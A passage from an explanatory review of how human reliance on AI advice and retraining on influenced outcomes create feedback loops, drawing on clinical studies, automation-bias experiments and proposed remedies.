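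A company that measured only agreement with its users would hardly notice the difference. In the careless group, errors double while agreement falls by only 1.5 percentage points. Agreement for the first version is higher in the careless group than in the careful one.

The rates would probably not stay fixed in practice. In the knapsack study, people followed better models more often, which makes them less likely to spoil a right answer but also less likely to catch a wrong one. A real model also doesn't copy every record. Training on many similar cases can average out some of users' mistakes if they are random and differ from person to person, but mistakes that many users share will remain.

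Retraining can also amplify an imbalance in the data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) imagine photographs of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds are labeled "nurse". A program that always picks the likelier label will label every new photograph "nurse". Once the data contains as many new photographs as old ones, the share labeled "nurse" will have risen from 67% to 83%. A program that assigned labels at random in the original proportions would keep the share at 67%, but it would mislabel more photographs.

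Fresh human labels limit this drift. Suppose that each update adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model, and that training shifts the bias in the data by at most δ (which here measures the model's distortion, unlike Sühr and colleagues' δ). Taori and Hashimoto prove that, if this distortion doesn't grow with the data set, the total shift never exceeds δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. If people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ, but if they label only a tenth, it is 10δ. The guarantee holds only if the model hasn't influenced the people who provide the human labels, which is hard to ensure when so many people use it.

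### Predictions that make themselves true

Even perfectly recorded outcomes can mislead a retrained model if its earlier predictions helped cause them. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary hospital that uses ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because ECMO is demanding and can cause serious complications, the hospital doesn't offer it to patients whose estimated chance of survival is below 10%.

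A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies, which seems to confirm the estimate. The same happens to similar patients over the next five years. When the hospital retrains the model on their records, the estimate for such patients drops to 0%, which makes doctors even less likely to offer them ECMO.

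The original 9% may have been accurate. The mistake was to treat a low chance of survival as evidence that ECMO wouldn't help. If ECMO later improved enough for 30% of these patients to survive with it, the hospital's records wouldn't show this, because none of them would receive ECMO.

The fall to zero is the extreme case. Retraining would lower the estimate to the survival rate without ECMO, which might be a few per cent. The estimate would probably fall little further, since the hospital already excludes the whole group. In this example the loop mostly makes a harmful rule permanent. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in cancer care, where a poor prognosis leads doctors to give palliative instead of curative treatment, and a system that keeps learning then trains on the outcomes.

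### Why good accuracy can hide harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a hospital can miss such harm when it checks the model's accuracy. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the rule withholds the treatment from the people it would help.

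In a hypothetical example, 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones all used to receive radiotherapy. Six months later, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones were alive. The new rule stops radiotherapy for patients with fast tumours, and only 20 of them now survive six months. Although 20 more people die, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, which means it has become better at separating survivors from non-survivors. The AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a model gives a higher estimate to a random survivor than to a random patient who died, counting ties as half.

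A rise in AUC can accompany either benefit or harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in a simple setting with two groups of patients, the outcome depends on which patients doctors treated before they had the model.

| Whom doctors treat when they use the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
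| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

Checking calibration would give the hospital a clue, because the model still estimates 40% survival for patients with fast tumours when only 20% survive. But a beneficial change would also upset calibration, so the mismatch shows only that something changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it made no difference to outcomes, and so was useless for their decisions. After retraining, the new version estimates 20%, which matches the records, and neither measure shows the harm any longer.

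The proof assumes that doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody, which is rarely true in practice. However, the simulations use moderate treatment effects, so the problem doesn't require extreme ones.

### Yearly updates in intensive care

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied how false alarms could spread through repeated model updates. They warned that doctors who act on an imperfect model change the data used to train its successors. In their example, a model wrongly labels a patient terminally ill, doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies early. The false alarm then enters the records as a correct prediction.

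Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated this feedback loop with about 31,000 real intensive-care records. The model predicted death within 48 hours. They first trained it on data from the late 1990s, then retrained it on each year's records and tested it on the next year's, up to 2019. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm changes the recorded outcome from survival to death.

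The results depended heavily on the cut-off for raising an alarm. The cut-off with the best starting score, on a measure combining missed deaths and false alarms, raised a false alarm for 19% of survivors. A stricter cut-off reduced this to 9% but gave a slightly lower starting score. From about 2002, the model with the stricter cut-off did better on average. When there were many false alarms, more flexible models also deteriorated faster, because they fitted the corrupted records more closely.

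In simulations by Adam and colleagues, human checking slowed a model's deterioration more than a stricter cut-off did. They compared a model with a 20% false-alarm rate, where checkers stopped half of the false alarms from changing a record, with an unchecked model that had a 10% rate. Both added about the same number of errors at the first update, but the checked model deteriorated less afterwards. A stricter cut-off removes only borderline false alarms, while the simulated checkers caught borderline and confident ones at random. Real doctors may well question borderline warnings more readily than confident ones, which would shrink the advantage of checking.

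These results show how the mechanism could work, but they don't measure how quickly hospital models deteriorate. In practice, doctors ignore many alarms, and most patients who receive a false alarm don't die as a result.

### When a successful warning looks false

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted event. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record, so the model appears less accurate the better the treatment works.

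When people act on a model's warning and reduce a danger, a new version retrained on the resulting records will underestimate that danger. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a score showing that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug and admissions fall. If an analyst then compares the original prescriptions with the later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is.

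The effect of repeated updates depends on how strongly doctors react to the model's estimates. Suppose that half of the patients with certain symptoms go into shock if untreated, but only 10% do if treated early, and that doctors treat anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. The first model estimates a 50% risk, so doctors treat these patients, and 10% go into shock. The second model, trained on those records, estimates a 10% risk. Doctors then stop treating patients with these symptoms, and the shock rate returns to 50%. If this continues, these patients go untreated under every other version of the model.

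If doctors respond less strongly, the estimates converge. Suppose an estimate of 50% leads doctors to cut the risk by half, and an estimate of 25% leads them to cut it by a quarter. Successive versions of the system then give estimates of 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 31%, eventually settling at 33%. That final estimate is correct as long as doctors keep responding in the same way. A doctor who took it for the risk without treatment would be wrong, because that risk is still 50%.

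These figures are invented, but Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns can occur when each new model replaces the last and learns only from the latest data. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse performance in use.

Real monitoring data can be equally ambiguous. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a model that predicts readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the last year of their data, readmissions may have been falling relative to the model's predictions, which they note could mean better care or worse calibration.

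### Remedies and what they cost

**Independently verified labels** prevent users' mistakes from being treated as ground truth. Sühr and colleagues suggest that outside experts confirm diagnoses or that doctors follow up patients to see whether the first diagnosis was right. In the earlier calculation with careless users, the long-run error rate falls from 20% to 10% if the company verifies a random fifth of the answers before each update and corrects any errors it finds. Verification takes expert time and has to be repeated, since Challen and colleagues note that changes in medical practice require expensive updates to verified data sets. It also would not have helped the ECMO patients, because the hospital had recorded their deaths correctly.

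**Groups treated without the model** show what happens when nobody acts on its predictions. Liley and colleagues propose a "hold-out set" of people for whom the hospital doesn't use the score, so that the next version can learn from outcomes the score didn't influence. If the model is useful, these people are worse off without it. In the invented example of shock, holding out 100 high-risk patients would lead to 40 more cases than treating them early.

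Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or wards to work with or without a model. Such trials can test whether patients do better, which accuracy scores cannot show. But they are expensive and can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. A comparison group also helps measure a treatment's value only if some of its members receive the treatment, so for ECMO, patients in the group without the model would have to be eligible for it.

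**Recording the treatment policy** lets developers separate a patient's risk from the effect of care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that developers need to know how doctors treated the patients in the original data, because the same change in AUC can mean harm or benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate the outcome under each treatment. The ECMO model would then estimate survival both with and without the machine.

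This requires detailed records, and ideally data from randomised trials. Without trial data, analysts must assume that they know every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others. Recording also has to start early, because once a hospital has stopped giving ECMO to a group of patients, its later records contain no data for estimating how such patients would do with it.

A simpler option is to retrain without the outcomes the model may have influenced. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that this could reduce the contamination. But those outcomes are often from high-risk patients, whose data matter most for training the next version.

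Avoiding retraining isn't safe either. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) note that a clinical model can become much less accurate as patients, their behaviour and their surroundings change. But even a sound update can temporarily lead to worse decisions. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites research in which an update disrupted users' sense of when to trust a system, and the joint accuracy of people and system dropped sharply until users adjusted. If developers collect training data during that period, the next version will learn from unusually poor decisions.

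## Experiments on accepting wrong AI advice

In the mathematical models, the speed at which errors build up depends on how often people follow wrong advice and how often they catch it. Experimenters can measure both because they know which advice is wrong, often having planted the errors themselves. The most informative experiments also record people's answers before they saw the advice.

In most of these experiments, participants make single decisions about written cases or images and don't learn whether they were right. The experiments test whether people accept the advice, but participants act on it only by answering on a screen.

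### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

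Wrong advice from a language model can mislead even doctors who have learned to question it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got versions with errors planted in three of the six cases. The group with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

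The average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the planted errors had no effect on the three cases with unchanged advice, the gap in the other three would be 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians didn't use the advice at all.

Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice, so the gaps they found reflect both the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study that compared wrong advice with no advice. The 223 health professionals in that study were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

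Planted errors may also differ from a system's own mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how 46 physicians working in dermatology responded to natural errors. The system, CORA, uses a language model and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, and after each answer saw CORA's choice and could change their own. CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48 decisions (35%).

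Other experiments give much lower figures, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. AI advice led them to change a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, where there was no wrong advice to follow.

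*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) also found that harm was rare in a trial where pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, or one per ten wrong predictions. A system that is wrong 2% of the time does limited damage even if people follow some of its mistakes. But the risk per mistake could grow. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs.

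### Members of the public

*Nature Medicine* published two studies of AI medical advice to the public in 2026, one with a fixed number of wrong answers and one with ordinary chatbot conversations.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the preprint of the first study, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 people without medical training each judge whether 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. AI help raised participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% but lowered it on the photographs that the AI got wrong.

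The same team gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for a skin condition. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, reports that wrong advice didn't lower their accuracy. This may be weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice had few right answers to overturn. In the same task, 320 medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that experience helps.

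In the other study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK imagined having the symptoms in one of ten medical scenarios. They had to choose what kind of care they needed and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care.

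Chatbot users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that users listed afterwards, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than the full set of suggestions. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

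Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models make fewer medical errors on standard tests. Better test scores may not help much, because the models in the study already identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario directly. But many users left out symptoms, and most had no way to know which ones mattered.

### Fluent explanations and citations

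Confident wording could explain why people accept wrong advice, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the advice itself. Xu and colleagues came close to separating the two by showing different groups the same kind of prediction with different explanations. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for participants without medical training.

| What participants saw with the AI's prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
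|---|---|---|
| Its confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| An explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI's advice more, whether the advice was right or wrong. In one case the AI mistook a mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the two halves of the mole didn't match, which is a real warning sign for melanoma. A layperson therefore had little reason to doubt it. The explanations rarely contained invented signs, but they often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see. According to Zewe's MIT News report on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model helped them.

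This harm does not show up in average accuracy. Because the AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs, the written explanation produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction. If the effects in the table held, the explanation would keep its lead whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A company that looked only at the average would therefore choose the display that did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

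An explanation adds content as well as fluency, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language strengthens automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A few people seem to use tone as evidence. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, one replied that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

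Citations can have a similar effect on experts. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each passage that CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians gave up their answer in 15 of 23 decisions if they thought at least one passage supported CORA, but in only 2 of 25 if they thought none did. Perceived support also made physicians more likely to adopt CORA's answer when it was right and they had initially been wrong (76.9% of the time, compared with 34% without it).

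These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they already agreed with the answer. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised non-experts' trust in an answer even though the researchers had picked the citations at random. Self-reported trust is weaker evidence than a changed decision, but the content of randomly picked citations can't explain the increase in trust.

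### Advice that fits what the user already thinks

Wrong advice that matches the user's own view is harder to study than advice that contradicts it, because the user's answer looks the same with or without the advice. AHRQ warns that confirmation bias may lead clinicians to examine an AI output less thoroughly when it reinforces what they already suspect, but presents this as a general risk, not as an experimental result.

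Chanda and colleagues' figures offer some indirect evidence. The physician and CORA were both wrong at first in 44 decisions, and the counts imply that the physician's final answer was wrong in all 44. When the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, the physician corrected the answer in 110 of 171 decisions. The 44 include cases where CORA chose a different wrong answer, so they don't measure agreement alone, but they do show that a chance to reconsider didn't help these physicians when the advice was also wrong. Anna would be in the same position if the chatbot shared her mistaken belief about the supplement.

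Several of Bean and colleagues' participants, like Anna, narrowed the answers they got by asking mainly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?"

A general belief that AI is reliable is also linked to accepting its errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked whether an AI had correctly copied values from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Some had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic factor. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong values. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making someone more sceptical would improve their work.

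Ability is one possible explanation for such a correlation. Zewe reports that in Xu and colleagues' study, the people who deferred most to the AI were those who did worst without it. They had the most to gain from good advice but were also the least able to tell when the AI was wrong.

### Investors

Financial advice is harder to mark as right or wrong, because a sensible investment can lose money and a reckless one can make money. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared chatbots with 190 professional advisers. Both recommended one of seven portfolios, ordered from safest to riskiest, to each of ten fictional clients. The AI recommendations were more cautious on average. ChatGPT's were 0.19 steps safer than the advisers' and Gemini's were 1.15 steps safer when the prompts left out personal details about the adviser.

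Baeckström and Matkovskyy estimate that each step towards safety lowers the expected return by about one percentage point a year while reducing long-term risk only a little. A client who followed Gemini's advice might never notice the loss, because the portfolio would still grow in most years. But no client acted on these recommendations, so the study does not show whether investors would accept them. The human advisers are also an imperfect standard, since they tended to recommend portfolios that resembled their own.

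Betting experiments come closer to measuring what people do with advice about money. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, discusses experiments in which people received simulated AI advice on sports bets. They often did worse than the accuracy of the advice would have allowed because they did not make full use of it.

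### The cost of rejecting good advice

Rejecting good advice can cause more errors than accepting bad advice. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment gave 128 wrong final answers, and readers can use the published totals to work out how they reached them.

| How the physician ended up wrong | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Started out wrong and did not adopt CORA's right answer | 61 |
| Started out wrong, and CORA was wrong too | 44 |
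| Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | 17 |
| Gave up a right answer although CORA was right | 6 |

Physicians failed to correct a wrong answer when CORA was right in more than three times as many cases as they gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong. CORA raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they would have reached 87.5% by copying it every time. The experiment only used questions for which CORA had rated its sources sufficient, so this result doesn't support copying it in a clinic.

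The same rejections would matter if a developer retrained CORA on the physicians' answers. The physicians corrected 34% of CORA's wrong answers but replaced 10% of its right ones with wrong ones. Under the simple retraining formula from the hospital and knapsack discussion, with exact copying and fixed rates, CORA's error rate would rise from 12.5% to 17.4% after one update and eventually settle at about 24%, even though its advice had made the physicians more accurate.

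Other studies have found similar losses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. In Bean and colleagues' study, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of users' final answers included one, so roughly half of the users who saw a relevant condition left it out.

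According to In-Mind, people override good advice because they want to contribute to a decision they are responsible for, underestimate the system's accuracy, and prefer advice from other people. For the last point, it cites a 2021 study of clinical decision aids by Gaube and colleagues. But people can sometimes be right to override the system. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI did better on subtle cases, but humans did much better when a photograph showed atypical symptoms or unrelated features.

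### Remedies at the moment of acceptance

One simple remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to decide first or to see the AI's suggestion first. Everyone made two decisions per image, to keep effort similar between the groups. When the AI was wrong, both laypeople and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

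People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, yet when CORA was wrong they abandoned 35% of their correct answers. Whether the advice comes before or after the person's own decision may matter less when the advice is mostly good. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses both as a first and as a second opinion.

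Stating the system's uncertainty is another option, but a number alone may not be enough. Xu and colleagues' simplest display included the AI's confidence level, but the AI's wrong predictions still lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6 points. Every group saw the confidence level, so without a comparison group, it remains possible that the number prevented a larger drop.

A warning about a particular answer has shown more promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The researchers averaged the ratings from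 three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to catch, because ChatGPT would not normally have made them. If several models had learned the same falsehood from similar training data, they might all give it a green light, which could make a doctor more confident in it.

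Xu and colleagues' results for laypeople suggest that explanations are a less reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system should indicate whether a source proves its answer or only covers the same subject. They did not test this, and it would work only if the system classified its sources correctly.

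In *Bias in the Loop*, offering some participants a bonus for high accuracy made no meaningful difference. Sühr and colleagues had not tested this in their knapsack study, which varied the bonus only for people without AI help. The effort required to correct an error mattered more. Participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values when they had to type in the correct value for each error they flagged. Many real systems similarly require one click to accept a suggestion but several steps to replace it. A developer could let users flag an error first and supply the correction later.

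Giving people more time may also make their errors smaller when they accept wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a right judgement for a wrong one about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure. But when they did so under time pressure, their estimates seemed to be further from the truth. That comparison rests on only 38 cases, and the researchers reported it without a significance test.

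## Experiments on learning from the outcome

People who accept wrong advice can find out that it was wrong if they see the result and get another chance to decide. Most experiments on one-off acceptance end before that point. In the few that continued, whether participants corrected their mistakes depended largely on what the results let them compare.

### Physicians and a meaningless AI label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. According to the instructions, an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients in random order, 30 with each label. For each one, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Afterward, the physicians rated the drug's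 effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. In Experiment 2, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

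| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians treated significantly more of the "high sensitivity" patients and rated the drug significantly more effective for them. After seeing all 60 results, the physicians in Experiment 1 rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug. In *Bias in the Loop*, by contrast, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors.

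### How acting on the label produced support for it

The physicians' own decisions made the label in Experiment 1 look accurate. The following calculation is not in the paper but uses its treatment rates. The expected recovery rate in each group is

- "high sensitivity": 0.893 × 70% + 0.107 × 20% ≈ 65%
- "low sensitivity": 0.557 × 70% + 0.443 × 20% ≈ 48%

An average physician therefore saw about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover, but only about 14 of the others. If the physician had treated everyone, 21 would have recovered in each group. The label was a self-fulfilling prediction because the supposedly more responsive patients got the drug more often and so recovered more often. A developer who retrained the AI on these recoveries without recording who got the drug would find the label confirmed.

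A physician could have avoided this mistake by looking only at treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in both groups. Judging how much the drug helped was harder, because it also required comparing them with untreated patients. The average physician left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated. The chance that none of three such patients recovers is 51%, so many physicians probably saw no "high sensitivity" patient recover without the drug.

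In Experiment 2, about 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered regardless of what the physician did, yet the ratings still differed by about 20 points. The misleading recovery rates in Experiment 1 therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The number of patients who took the drug and recovered still differed between the groups in Experiment 2. The treatment rates imply about 16 in the "high sensitivity" group and 8 in the other. A physician who remembered those successes and forgot the untreated patients would have had twice as many reasons to believe the drug worked for the first group as for the second. Vinas and colleagues describe this as a causal illusion, a mistaken belief that one thing causes another, which is especially likely when treatment and recovery are both common.

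The ratings are another hint that physicians neglected the untreated patients. They were almost the same for a drug that raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points as for one that did nothing. In both experiments 70% of treated patients recovered, and the rating for the "high sensitivity" group was close to 70, as would be expected if physicians considered only the patients they had treated. But this doesn't explain the lower ratings for the other group, and the two drugs were rated in separate experiments by different physicians.

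### Bias or reasonable deference

The label can influence how effective people think a drug is even when it doesn't change whom they treat. In an earlier experiment, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) gave members of the public a similar task, without describing the classification as the work of an AI. Some participants had an ample budget for the drug and others a tight one, though both could treat everyone. When the drug worked equally well for all patients, participants with ample budgets treated patients with and without the "highly sensitive" label at similar rates, but still rated the drug more effective for those with the label.

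This result suggests that people partly repeated what the instructions had told them. With a tight budget, participants also gave less of the drug to the "barely sensitive" patients and rated it lower for them. A statistical analysis attributed the lower rating to the smaller number of doses.

It is less clear whether the physicians were wrong to trust the label. Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and that these physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the drug. The researchers also didn't tell them whether the AI had passed any tests, so many may have assumed that it had. Deferring to it could have been a sensible response to uncertainty. Vinas and colleagues still argue that the physicians' ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries they had seen.

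In Experiment 1, the physicians treated about 27 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 others. By a rough calculation, chance can easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points between recovery rates in groups this small, or hide a real one. Equal recovery rates should have weakened a physician's belief in the label, but they couldn't rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

The belief that the useless drug worked is harder to defend. Across both groups in Experiment 2, physicians treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. If the drug did nothing, chance would rarely make the two recovery rates differ by more than about 25 points, and the average ratings were far above that. The instructions also warned that nobody had yet proved the drug effective.

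Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying the results to real clinics. The participants came from an online recruitment platform and reported their own profession. They had no medical histories and could only choose whether or not to treat. The label also appeared before each decision, and the researchers did not test whether physicians would have relied on it less if they had first recorded their own view.

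### When the AI's answer takes the place of the outcome

In many tasks nobody tells users the correct answer, and the AI's answer is the only response they get. Glickman and Sharot studied what people learn in that situation in experiments with 1,401 participants (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

In the main experiment, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "more sad" for half of the sets. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a small bias. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time, a bias about five times as large as the participants'.

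A new group of 50 people showed almost no bias at first, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged another 300 sets of faces. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the network's gradually became more biased. These were "more sad" 56.3% of the time over the 300 sets and 61.4% of the time in the last block.

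A chain of only people did not amplify the bias. Participants who learned from the first group's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. People who then saw those participants' answers went from saying "more sad" 50.6% of the time to 51.5%, which was not a significant change either.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias towards "more sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. The only pattern in the random answers was that "more sad" was more common, so the network always chose it, as the photograph-labelling program did with the more common label in Taori and Hashimoto's example.

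Believing that they were dealing with an AI also affected how people responded. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them and 11% of the time when a person did. Glickman and Sharot then swapped the descriptions. Participants changed 32% of their answers when they disagreed with a person whom they took for an AI, but only 17% when they disagreed with an AI whom they took for a person. Both swapped groups became more biased over time, answering "more sad" about 55% of the time by the last block, but less biased than people who knew they were dealing with an AI.

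The experiment covers only one turn of the loop, since nobody retrained the network on the third group's answers. It also doesn't show how long the bias lasts. But it does show that practice alone doesn't reliably correct an error. In the original group, which had no AI, the bias shrank after the first block, while people whose only feedback came from the biased network got worse with practice.

A similar error can persist for at least a short time after the AI's advice stops. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) asked 86 first- and third-year medical students to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. The students knew that the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common, and had practised on 12 images. Half then classified 60 images with advice from a simulated AI, while the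 other half worked alone. The AI was right about 50 images but wrong about all ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

Next, both groups classified 25 new images without help.

| Type of image | Students who had the AI | Students who worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% dark cells, with AI advice available to the first group | 35% errors | 1% errors |
| 40% dark cells, after the advice stopped | 26% errors | 1% errors |
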